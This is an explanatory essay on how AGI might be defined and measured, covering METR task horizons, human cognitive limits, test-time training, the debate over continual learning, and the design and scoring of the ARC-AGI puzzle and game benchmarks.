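In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists ways that METR itself acknowledges its tasks differ from real jobs: they involve no other people, few have penalties for mistakes, and few require careful use of scarce resources. He concludes that the graph gives almost no information about whether AI will replace workers.

As a rough check, OpenAI reported that in October 2026 its agents finished, without human intervention, 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 23 and 13 per cent in March. On METR's curve, with k equal to 1, a system with a 16-hour horizon would succeed at about 84 per cent of three-hour tasks and 73 per cent of six-hour tasks. The newer agents therefore did much worse on real work than an older model did on the benchmark.

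Part of the gap comes from the people used for comparison. METR times professionals who are new to the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay from November 2026, estimates that somebody who knows the project well could finish up to ten times faster. At tenfold, a horizon of 16 hours for a newcomer would be 1.6 hours for an insider, and the curve would predict success rates of 35 per cent at three hours and 21 per cent at six, which OpenAI's agents exceeded.

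Fitting a METR-style curve to OpenAI's two October figures, with three and six hours as typical task lengths, gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 2.4 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of only about 17 minutes. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, the essay estimates the 80 per cent horizon at 16 minutes from OpenAI's data and nine minutes for Google. On METR's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80 per cent horizon of about four hours. Agents at work can finish some long tasks but also fail at many short ones, which suggests that length is only one of the reasons they fail.

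### Why machines fail at long tasks

Small errors add up over a long job. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time completes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), and a 500-step job less than 1 per cent of the time. It fails this often even though its accuracy stays constant, unlike that of Mackworth's volunteers, which fell as the hours passed. A system that notices and repairs its mistakes can do far better on long jobs.

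Random slips explain only part of the failures. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours on the original tasks. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed on every attempt at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an even chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only about 3 per cent of the time. Most of the failures were therefore due to something about the particular task, and trying again would not have helped.

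Systems also lose track of what they have done. A long job can produce more text than fits in the context window, so the software around the model has to discard old material or summarize it. METR's typical example of a long task is fixing a complex program where each repair reveals a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. If a summary omits a failed attempt, the system may repeat it.

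### Attending to many things at once

A person who tries to do two simple things at once usually does one of them late. Harold Pashler reviewed the experiments in *Dual-Task Interference in Simple Tasks* (1994). In a typical one, a volunteer hears a tone and calls it high or low, then sees a letter and presses a matching key. When the letter follows soon after the tone, the key press is delayed, and shorter gaps cause longer delays. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period.

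Pashler located the bottleneck in choosing a response. If the experimenters make the letter harder to see, the delay barely grows, because the volunteer can work out what the letter is while still busy with the tone. If they make the choice of key harder, the delay grows by the full extra time the choice takes. People can therefore perceive one thing while deciding about another, but they apparently can't make two decisions at once.

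Trazzi and Yampolskiy list this limit with two others. People often miss an item that appears a fraction of a second after one they have noticed in a rapid stream, and they can hold only a few things in mind. George Miller estimated that people can hold seven items, give or take two. Nelson Cowan's *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001) lowered the estimate to about four when people are prevented from rehearsing or grouping the items. Grouping lets people remember much more. An experienced chess player, for example, can remember a whole formation of pieces as one item. Zenon Pylyshyn and Ron Storm found a similar limit in 1988, when people could follow only four or five identical moving objects on a screen.

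Machines hold far more. The largest context windows of 2026 take a million or more tokens (words and fragments of words), enough for several long novels. But models use long inputs less well than short ones. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. Models did best when it came first or last. With the answer in the middle of 20 or more documents, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no documents. In *Context Rot* (2025), the database company Chroma tested 18 newer models and found that their performance still fell as the input grew, even on tasks as simple as finding a sentence or copying out a text.

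One likely reason is the way transformers work. At each step the model gives every earlier piece of text a weight, and the weights add up to 1, so the relevant passage competes with everything else. Suppose the model rates one passage a thousand times as relevant as any other. Among a thousand others it gets half of the total weight, but among a million it gets a tenth of 1 per cent. Real models repeat this calculation many times and can learn to focus much more sharply, so these figures illustrate the problem but do not predict performance. People often make better use of the text they take in, even though models can take in more. A programmer quoted in *If AGI Means Everything People Do* found in January 2025 that people were much better than language models at not getting distracted.

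Copying a model offers a way round crowding, because each copy has its own context window. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 working days of agents' effort for every eight hours of human labour, and that a growing number of researchers ran four or more agents at once. A person would have to hire other people to do anything similar.

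The gain from running copies depends on how much of the work they can share. If a fraction s of a job must be done in sequence and n copies share the rest equally, the job takes s + (1 − s)/n of its original time. When a fifth of the work must be done in sequence, ten copies finish the job about 3.6 times as fast, and no number of copies can finish it more than five times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, which engineers worked out for computers with several processors. By similar reasoning, METR does not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand copies could solve them in an hour.

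The formula leaves out the effort of coordination, which can be large. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. On financial analysis, which divides into separate questions, a team under a coordinating agent beat a single agent by about 81 per cent. On planning tasks where each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Agents in a team had to use part of their fixed computation allowance to exchange messages, and each knew only part of the plan. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2025 that a team of agents was much better than one at research questions, but used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat.

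Most definitions of AGI ignore this extra capacity. In Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme, working memory counts for at most ten points, so a system that can hold a library in its context window scores no higher than one that matches a proficient adult. Copies don't count, because the scheme tests one system at a time. OpenAI's charter is again the exception, since a hundred copies doing a clerk's work would produce great economic value.

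### Tasks that suit people badly

Some tasks are hard for people because of how brains work, not because the tasks are complicated. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from early 2025, gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers. Children learn the method at school. It takes a few million tiny operations, which a phone can do with the energy in about 0.00003 grams of fat. A person would need weeks and would almost certainly make a mistake. The cheapest smartphone multiplies more pairs of such numbers in a second than anyone could in a lifetime.

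Chess is an intermediate case. When Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, it used 480 custom chips and won only two games, with three draws and one loss. Machines are now far better than people at chess, but they can't play a lifetime of human chess in a second, as they can with multiplication. According to the essay, this is because chess rewards a sense of which positions are good, which trained human brains are fairly good at, as well as exact calculation, which they are not. Programs that relied mainly on calculation were already much stronger than the best players, and they improved further when programmers added neural networks, which supply something like that sense.

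People struggle with statistics that involve many variables because their working memory is limited. Four yes-or-no facts about a patient can combine in 16 ways, and a doctor could learn what each combination means, but thirty facts can combine in more than a billion ways. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies, mostly about health and behaviour, that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or statistical table. On average, the mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate. They were substantially better in a third to nearly half of the studies, while the experts were substantially better in at most a sixth. Yampolskiy's example of the retina photograph is more extreme, since no person has learned to tell from one whether someone smokes.

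How well people solve a problem also depends on how it is presented. Trazzi and Yampolskiy describe the Linda problem, in which people think Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. They also cite work showing that people are better at statistical prediction when they see the information as frequencies, such as 3 people out of 100. Their explanation is that evolution equipped us for particular problems, not for abstract probability.

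The roboticist Hans Moravec described the opposite pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in the 1980s. He wrote that it was fairly easy to give computers adult ability at intelligence tests or draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. He argued that this was because sight and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought is recent. Seeing and moving feel effortless to us, so we underestimate how much computation they need.

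Moravec's examples have aged unevenly. People used to beat machines easily at recognising objects in photographs, but by 2025 the essay on what humans are bad at already listed that lead as lost. His broader point, that tasks easy for people are hard for machines, has held up better. *If AGI Means Everything People Do* quotes a joke that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, before it could reliably plan a weekend in Boston. More recently, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

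*If AGI Means Everything People Do* expected machines to have difficulty with jobs that don't look as hard as mathematics. One is planning a child's summer, which requires asking several busy adults the right questions at the right times and keeping track of camp dates, ages and holidays. Another is working on a software company's support desk, where a new employee gradually learns the common faults and whom to ask about the others. The specialists behind the essay agreed that learning and memory would be among the last obstacles.

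METR's November tests found a similar weakness in judgement. METR asked models to design new ways of evaluating AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. Training may be part of the reason. Developers can automatically reward a model when its program runs or its proof is correct, but nobody can quickly check whether a research direction was worth choosing. If that is the main cause, the weakness is due more to the difficulty of scoring judgement than to any lasting difference between brains and computers.

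### More work and new kinds of work

Endurance and the ability to attend to many things at once mainly let a system do more of the same work, as a tireless clerk or a hundred copies of one could process more forms. A system that infers smoking habits from images of the retina widens the range of tasks, because no unaided person could do that in any amount of time.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related distinction between three kinds of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote. Speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose combined performance in many general fields far exceeds that of anything that exists now. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

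Existing systems partly fit Bostrom's definitions of speed and collective superintelligence. They usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, and companies can run thousands of copies. But the definitions also require breadth. A fast system must be able to do everything people can, and a crowd of systems must together do well in many fields. Quality superintelligence also requires more than skill at a task people are badly suited to. A phone is vastly better than any mathematician at multiplying 1,000-digit numbers, but it has none of a mathematician's other abilities.

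Doing more work can widen the range of problems a worker can solve, if the worker learns. A person who spends ten years on a problem becomes able to do things that were impossible at the start, and a research institute can solve problems that would take one scientist several lifetimes. Bostrom thought that each of his three kinds of superintelligence could in time develop the technology to build the others. A system that forgets each session gains much less from running all year, because it starts the last day with the same abilities as the first, apart from whatever it has left in its notes. Running for longer therefore helps a machine more if it keeps what it learns, the ability for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 no points.

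### Whether escaping the limits makes a system general

Freedom from human limits is not sufficient for AGI. A pocket calculator doesn't tire, lose its place or make the conjunction error in the Linda problem, and it is superhuman at arithmetic, which suits people badly. A million calculators would also escape the human limit on doing several things at once, but nobody would call them general.

People have all the limits described in this section. Their attention drops after half an hour of watching for something, and they make one decision at a time, hold about four things in mind and struggle with long multiplication. Most definitions still use people as the standard example of general intelligence, and even LeCun, who thinks people are specialised, compares machines with them. A machine with the same limits could satisfy any definition that asks for human-level ability.

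One reply is that human limits helped make people general. Because people can hold only a few items in mind at once, they have to pick out what matters and group the rest. Majeed treats this kind of abstraction as central to AGI, arguing that people plan well because they discard most sensory information and build a small model of the task. That may be true, and it would explain why a model with a million-token context window can still lose track of a task. But a machine could learn to abstract without having the same memory limit.

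Some definitions demand more than human performance. Goldfeder and colleagues' superhuman adaptable intelligence must surpass people at everything they do and adapt to useful tasks that people cannot do. It would have to escape at least some human limits, because a machine with a person's memory and speed could hardly surpass the best person at everything. Greater stamina might be enough to beat many people at work that lasts all night, but tasks that no person can learn would require new kinds of ability.

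Trazzi and Yampolskiy propose capping an AGI's speed, memory and storage, and building in some human biases, so that it is no more capable than an average person "while still exhibiting general intelligence". They think even 10 gigabytes of storage, which is less than many phones now hold, would be too much, because the system could store nearly all of the English Wikipedia of 2018 and so have knowledge that no human has. Their machine would meet a definition of AGI that required an average person's abilities, but not the definition in OpenAI's charter or Hendrycks and colleagues' standard of a well-educated adult.

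## What counts as adapting a system to a task?

The AI pioneer John McCarthy wanted machines to do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand", according to a paraphrase by Hernández-Orallo that Chollet quotes. But every AI system has had some preparation, so a claim that one solved a problem without adaptation can mean very different things. Some people would make the claim about a model trained on thousands of similar problems but not on this one, while others would make it only if the model received nothing except the problem. To compare such claims, we need to know who adapted the system, when, and whether the change lasts.

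### Help with an unfamiliar card game

Suppose a friend invents a card game. Two players each hold five cards, numbered 1 to 5. In each of five rounds, both put down a card at the same time, and the higher card wins unless the two add up to 6, in which case the lower one wins. So a 1 beats a 5, and a 2 beats a 4. Equal cards score nothing. The rules are short, but a beginner has to work out their consequences. For instance, once your opponent has played the 1, your 5 can't lose.

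The table is ordered from the most preparation to the least. A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its memory and carries out its actions.

| Help with the card game | Who adapts the system, and when | Left for the system to find out | What lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a system: a program that works through all 14,400 ways the cards can fall | Programmers, beforehand | Nothing | A program that plays only this game |
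| Lookalike tasks: training on millions of card games with random rules | Developers, beforehand | Which rules this game has and how to exploit them | New weights |
| Fine-tuning: further training on thousands of recorded games of this kind | Developers, beforehand | What to do in positions missing from the records | New weights |
| Test-time training: brief training on exercises made from a few finished games | The system, during the test, by a procedure that developers wrote | Tactics that the finished games don't show | Usually nothing, because the old weights return |
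| Hand-written harness: software that lists the cards still in play and makes the model check each move | Developers, beforehand | Which card to play | The software |
| General tools: a notepad and a way to run programs | The system, during play | Whether to write a program, and which one | Any files it saves |
| Worked examples: the rules and three finished games | The system, during play, from a user's text | Tactics that the examples don't show | Nothing |
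| Plain instructions: the rules alone | The system, during play, from a user's text | All the tactics | Nothing |
| Nothing but the problem: a hand of cards and the result of each round | The system, during play | The rules and the tactics | Nothing |

A player in the last row could take a long time to discover the rule about adding up to 6. If both players choose cards at random, a 5 meets a 1 in only 35 per cent of games, so about one player in nine would still not have seen this pairing after five games. A user who picks three finished games as examples can make sure they include this pairing, which is a form of help.

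The order is approximate because the amount of help varies within each row. An engineer could put so many hints into a harness that it amounted to a program for playing this game, and a user could write a very long prompt that did much the same. Developers also combine several kinds of help, so a claim may mention only one of them.

### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning is when a model gets better at a task by using information in its input, without changing its weights. Suppose a user gives a chatbot the rules of the card game, three finished games and a new position, and asks which card to play. The model turns the text into numbers. Each layer then updates the numbers for every word using those for earlier words, giving more weight to words that seem relevant. The numbers for a 5 in the new position can therefore pick up information from an earlier round in which a 5 lost to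 a 1. The model uses the final numbers to predict the next word, here the name of a card. The intermediate numbers disappear when the session ends.

Nobody has to train a model specifically to do this. Ordinary text contains many repeated patterns, such as lists of English words with their French translations, and a model that uses the pattern predicts the next entry better. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) studied how far this ability went in OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights. Developers at the time usually fine-tuned a model for each task on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put between zero and about a hundred examples into the prompt, without fine-tuning.

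GPT-3 answered 64.3 per cent of a set of trivia questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0 per cent with one example and 71.2 per cent with many. The last figure was the best at the time for any model that answered without looking things up. The examples probably helped by showing what sort of answer to give, since a trivia question about one subject doesn't contain the answer to the next. Other tests, such as using an unfamiliar word in a sentence after seeing one definition, depended more on information in the prompt. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. In the card game, a model might do well because its training text described other games in which the lowest card beats the highest.

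GPT-3 could process only 2,048 tokens at a time, about three pages of text. The million-token context windows of 2026 can hold a rulebook and thousands of finished games, so in-context learning can draw on far more experience than it could in 2020.

### Training during the test

Test-time training also changes the weights. Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied it to ARC, Chollet's collection of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow an unstated rule, and the system has to apply the rule to a new grid. With three pairs, the procedure has four steps:

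1. Hide the answer to one pair and use the other two as worked examples. Doing this for each pair, with the examples in both orders, gives six practice exercises.
2. Make more exercises, up to a limit of 250, by rotating, flipping or recolouring all the grids together, which leaves the underlying pattern intact.
3. Train the model briefly on the exercises, changing only a small set of extra weights called an adapter.
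4. Use the adapted model to solve the real puzzle, then discard the adapter.

This raised a small model's accuracy on 80 puzzles from 5 to 29 per cent. The model solved 55 per cent fewer puzzles when the researchers left out the rotations and recolourings, and 38 per cent fewer when the exercises had no worked examples.

Some of this success came from the researchers' knowledge. They knew that rotating an ARC puzzle preserves its pattern, and they had already fine-tuned the model on artificial puzzles like ARC's. On BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, they used no such knowledge, and test-time training raised accuracy from 50.5 to 57.8 per cent. This smaller gain is probably a better guide to how much the method helps on a task its developers know nothing about.

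*ARC Prize 2024* (2024) describes test-time training as a dominant approach to the puzzles among systems built on language models. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme version called CompressARC. It starts each puzzle with random weights, trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes and then answers it. It solved a fifth of one set this way. CompressARC learns everything during the test, but its developers designed the network for these puzzles, so it belongs in both the first and fourth rows of the table.

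### Training a system to adapt

A system can also learn by trial and error without changing its weights. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) describes DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which acts in a simulated three-dimensional world whose rules may be hidden from it. For example, a purple cube might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when they come close together. The agent gets a reward only when it reaches the goal. Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory, so what it discovers in one attempt can help in the next. The software clears the agent's memory when the series of attempts ends.

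The team trained the agent on tasks from a pool of 25 billion, using software that picked those neither too easy nor too hard. The team then wrote 30 tasks by hand, checked that none was in the training set and gave them to the agent and to human players. The agent's scores rose about as steeply as people's over the first few attempts, though lag in the game may have held the people back. On a larger set of 1,000 computer-generated tasks, the agent improved with practice on more than 80 per cent.

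Nobody adapted the agent to the 30 tasks, but training on billions of related tasks had taught it how to explore such a world. Agents trained on a pool of 200 million tasks did worse than agents trained on the larger pool. Language-model companies now use a comparable method. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where language models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel.

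### New to the builders as well

Developer-aware generalisation, in Chollet's sense, covers only problems that are new to both the system and its developers. The developers count as part of the system, so whatever they knew counts as the system's own experience.

ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s, solved geometric analogy puzzles like those in intelligence tests, but would not meet this standard because its developer had written the method into it. Chollet thinks people meet the equivalent standard, with evolution in place of the developer, because people today cope with situations that none of their ancestors faced.

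The standard is harder to apply to a system with very broad training. The friend's card game is new to everyone, but a company that trained its model on millions of random card games would have prepared it for games of this kind. The Adaptive Agent's 30 tasks have the same weakness, since they were new to the agent but took place in a world its builders had designed. One required using an object as a tool to move another, a situation that hardly ever arose in training, and the agent couldn't solve it although people could.

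Keeping test questions secret is therefore not enough. Chollet and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3 used the correct names for ARC's colours even though the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC. Puzzles of this type must have been common in its training data, even if the secret ones weren't included. Outsiders rarely know everything a company trained its model on, so they can seldom prove that a problem was new in Chollet's sense.

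### Covering every task or learning each one

If a company trained a model on every puzzle, game and job anyone has thought of and then fixed its weights, the model would look general, because users would seldom find a task it couldn't do. But its success would not be evidence that it could learn, because its developers had already trained it on those tasks. A system that knew much less but worked out the friend's card game by playing it would show more of the ability Chollet wants to measure.

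The requirement "without adaptation" makes more sense as a ban on other people adapting the system to the task. It can't reasonably rule out all change in the system, because the second system adapts during the task, and a person who learns the card game changes too.

Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, builds a definition on this idea. Artificial Adaptive Intelligence (AAI) is his name for a stage between narrow and general AI. A system has it, for a given range of tasks, to the extent that it meets three conditions:

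- It performs competitively with a specialist system on each task.
- The settings that people choose for it, such as how much each training step changes the weights, stay the same from task to task.
- It reconfigures itself according to what it works out about each task.

The last condition rules out the company's model. Kriuk writes that a fixed system that had learned every task in training "is not adaptive; it is pretrained". AAI doesn't require generality, since a program that tunes itself perfectly to one family of equations would count as AAI for that family.

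Kriuk also proposes an adaptivity index, α = (1 − h/H) · ρ. Here h is the number of settings that people have to choose for each task, H is the number for a hand-tuned specialist, and ρ is the system's performance as a share of the specialist's. If the specialist needs 50 settings and the system needs 5 and performs 95 per cent as well, the index is 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The company's fixed model, with no settings to choose and the same performance, would score higher, at 0.95. The index leaves out the third condition, so it doesn't separate a system that learns a task from one that could already do it.

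The definition is also unclear about prompts. Kriuk accepts in-context learning as a way for a system to reconfigure itself, but he counts a person's choice of prompt as a setting. Any player has to be told the rules of the card game, so the rules alone can hardly disqualify a machine, but three pages of tactics could. One reasonable limit is to allow whatever help a human beginner would get. Brown and colleagues similarly suggested that one example, or sometimes none, made the fairest comparison with people.

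### Does general intelligence need continual learning?

A system could learn the card game well in an afternoon and retain none of what it learned the next day. Continual learning means improving after release in a way that lasts, and researchers disagree about whether a general intelligence needs it.

*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) argues that a general intelligence must keep learning because the world keeps changing and producing new tasks. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue that the world is so much more complex than any system that a system's knowledge is always approximate and needs constant updating. Hassabis also lists continual learning among the abilities that AI still lacks, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive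 by 2028* (2026).

Current systems can keep notes between sessions, but Dwarkesh Patel objects that notes can't replace experience. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he imagines a student who tries the saxophone for the first time, writes down what she learned and leaves. The next beginner reads the notes, has one session and adds to them. However many students take a turn, the notes would never let the last one play well on the first attempt.

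Amodei gave the opposing argument in an interview with Patel in February 2026. He thinks broad training combined with in-context learning "may just be enough" for a system with the abilities he has forecast. Training gives a model far more knowledge than any person has, and a million tokens of context hold as much as someone could read in days or weeks. He compared in-context learning to a somewhat weaker and shorter-lived form of learning on the job. A new programmer might need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a model can read it at the start of each session. He also saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise argues that context and stored memories can replace weight updates for most practical purposes.

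Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written record of past work. Much of the disagreement is about how many other jobs have such a record. A page of notes could contain everything worth knowing about the card game, but probably not a good editor's sense of which parts of an interview will keep an audience interested.

Experiments support both sides to some extent. Tablan (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, gave models with fixed weights a store of rules, written in ordinary language and drawn from feedback on earlier work. The models' success rates rose as the store filled, but stayed flat without it. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods of teaching one small model to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions. A method that only rewrote the model's instructions raised its finance score by almost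 40 per cent, but nearly all of the gain vanished after the biology stage. The only method to finish at or above the starting score on all three tasks changed the weights while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour. Tablan's rules may have lasted better because a store can grow, whereas new instructions tend to displace old ones.

Changing a model's weights to teach it a new task can overwrite what it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Earlier research also found that a model can recite a newly stored fact more easily than it can use it. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) starts from that finding. In its experiments, which taught models twenty facts one after another, training on varied examples of a fact did more than repetition to help models use it to answer new questions.

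Whether AGI needs continual learning also depends on the definition. Chollet asks how efficiently a system learns, which a tester can measure within one session. Nilsson's employment test requires a system to do whole jobs, many of which depend on months of experience. Hendrycks and colleagues require long-term memory and don't accept looking up notes as a substitute, so a store like Tablan's would not meet their definition.

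Companies have a further reason to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that benchmark results, safety reviews and software tests describe one set of weights, so a company that updates the weights can no longer rely on those findings. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* adds that a test before release would show only what a model could do on the day of the test. Tests for AGI would have the same limit, because a system that kept learning could fail in March and pass in June without anyone adapting it.

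## How do AI systems do on puzzles and games they have not been prepared for?

Chollet published his ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something that neither it nor its developers have seen before. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit he set up with Mike Knoop in 2024, runs the original test and two later versions, and tests companies' models on them. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of static puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of games without instructions. Every leading model scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared in March 2026, but by September one had scored 99.9 per cent.

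### The grid puzzles

In ARC-AGI-1, the test-taker has to infer a rule from a few pairs of grids, which have up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. In an easy puzzle, the first grid in each pair might contain several grey shapes, and the second might show the same shapes with the largest one in red. People spend about 30 seconds on a typical puzzle.

Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old puzzles does not help with new ones. Each also has too few examples for a method that needs thousands of cases to find a pattern. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the games, these features kept the benchmark useful from 2019 to 2024, while models were overtaking people on many other tests.

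The first programs to make progress relied on search. The winning program in a 2020 competition solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of prewritten operations until one reproduced all the examples. This becomes impractical as rules get longer, because a library of 100 operations allows 100 million sequences of four but 10,000 trillion sequences of eight.

Increasing the size of language models made little difference. Even in March 2026, models that answered without reasoning first did poorly on ARC-AGI-1. The foundation says this is because such models can only recall and blend patterns from their training data. They may also do poorly because they use a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text, which leaves no room to try out a rule and check it against the examples.

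Scores rose once systems did more work on each puzzle. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system from June 2024 that reached 43 per cent by having a language model write and refine thousands of programs per puzzle, at a total cost of $40,000. In that year's competition, a system using test-time training reached 53.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and o3, language models that reason at length before they answer, then made real progress without a custom search program around them.

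ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps. More than 400 people tried the puzzles, typically taking about five minutes on each. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent. ARC Prize (2025) reported 37.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54 per cent for a system from the company Poetiq that repeatedly revised its own answers. By July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic's new model had reached 90.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1.

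### Training on lookalike puzzles

The foundation doubts that these scores reflect learning alone. Companies can't train on the hidden puzzles, but they can produce others like them in four steps:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style.
2. Have it solve them.
3. Check the solutions automatically, which is easy because a proposed rule either reproduces the example grids or doesn't.
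4. Train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and start again.

Once a model has trained on millions of puzzles, a hidden one is likely to resemble something it was trained on, which leaves the model little to work out. The winners of the 2025 competition openly used artificial puzzles, along with test-time training. Companies also had many examples to copy, because ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for every private one.

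The foundation believes that leading companies' models have had such training, by accident or on purpose. Its evidence is that Gemini 3 used ARC's colour code unprompted, in phrases such as "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". But the public puzzles have been online since 2019, so the model could have picked up the code from ordinary web pages. This doesn't show that Google trained the model on similar puzzles, or how much familiarity with ARC raised its score.

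The paper concludes more broadly that reasoning models do well only in fields that their training covers and where a computer can check the answers, while human reasoning is not tied to knowledge in this way. That contrast seems overstated, since people also reason much better about chess or medicine after years of study. A more secure conclusion is that test designers need private tasks that differ in kind from the public ones if they want to know whether a system can handle something new.

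### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 contains 135 games. The public can play 25 of them, which serve only to show the format. The foundation uses another 55, called "semi-private", to test companies' models over the internet, under agreements that the companies won't keep the data. It reserves the last 55 for its competition.

Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo the last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. Models receive a short prompt that includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the foundation gave its human testers the same information. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. In the game tu93, which resembles a maze with guards and moving patrols, a player has to work out how to move, what is dangerous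 and where to go.

Each public game has six to ten levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers excluded letters, numbers, pictures of real objects and conventions such as green for "go", and they gave each game a meaningless four-character name so the name could not hint at the goal.

They also checked that the games differed from one another. They considered two games too alike if a single program could solve both and was at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions put together. If the separate solutions were 1,000 lines each, a single program of 1,000 lines or fewer would suggest the games were too alike. This applies an idea from Kolmogorov complexity, that things with a short joint description have much in common.

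The foundation also tested each game with up to a million random moves to confirm that only the introductory level could be won by chance. On the first level of ls20, random play succeeds about once in 355 tries.

### How people did

To set a human standard, the foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to try candidate games in 90-minute sessions, with a $5 bonus for each game they finished. The 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 games. About ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level.

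The foundation's claim that people can solve 100 per cent of ARC-AGI-3 is based on this rule. It means that at least two people have solved each game, but a typical person finishes far fewer than all of them. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the public games. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only two out of 14 finished bp35 and two out of 12 finished sp80. Across all the public games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 per cent.

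The selection of games favours people, because the foundation revised or dropped games that people found too hard and had no such rule for games that machines found too hard. People also tried about nine games in a session, so they gained some experience of the genre, though each game was new to them. However, they had only one attempt at each game and no notepad.

### The scoring rule

A system's score depends on how far it gets and how many actions it takes. An action is a move that affects the game, such as a key press or a click, so thinking and running calculations don't count. For each level, the foundation sets the baseline at the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it, or the higher of the two middle numbers if an even number of people finished.

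If h is the baseline and a is the number of actions that the system took, the score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The score for a game with n levels is a weighted average in which later levels count for more:

E = (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n)

A game's score can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. The final result is the average of all the game scores.

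Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 20 actions, and an agent completes the first three in 20, 25 and 40 actions.

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 3 | 40 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | **3.03** |

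The agent's game score is 3.03/15, or about 20 per cent. Completing three levels could have earned it at most 6/15, because the two levels it did not complete carry the other 9 points. It also lost three quarters of the marks for level 3, because it took twice as many actions as the baseline and the ratio is squared.

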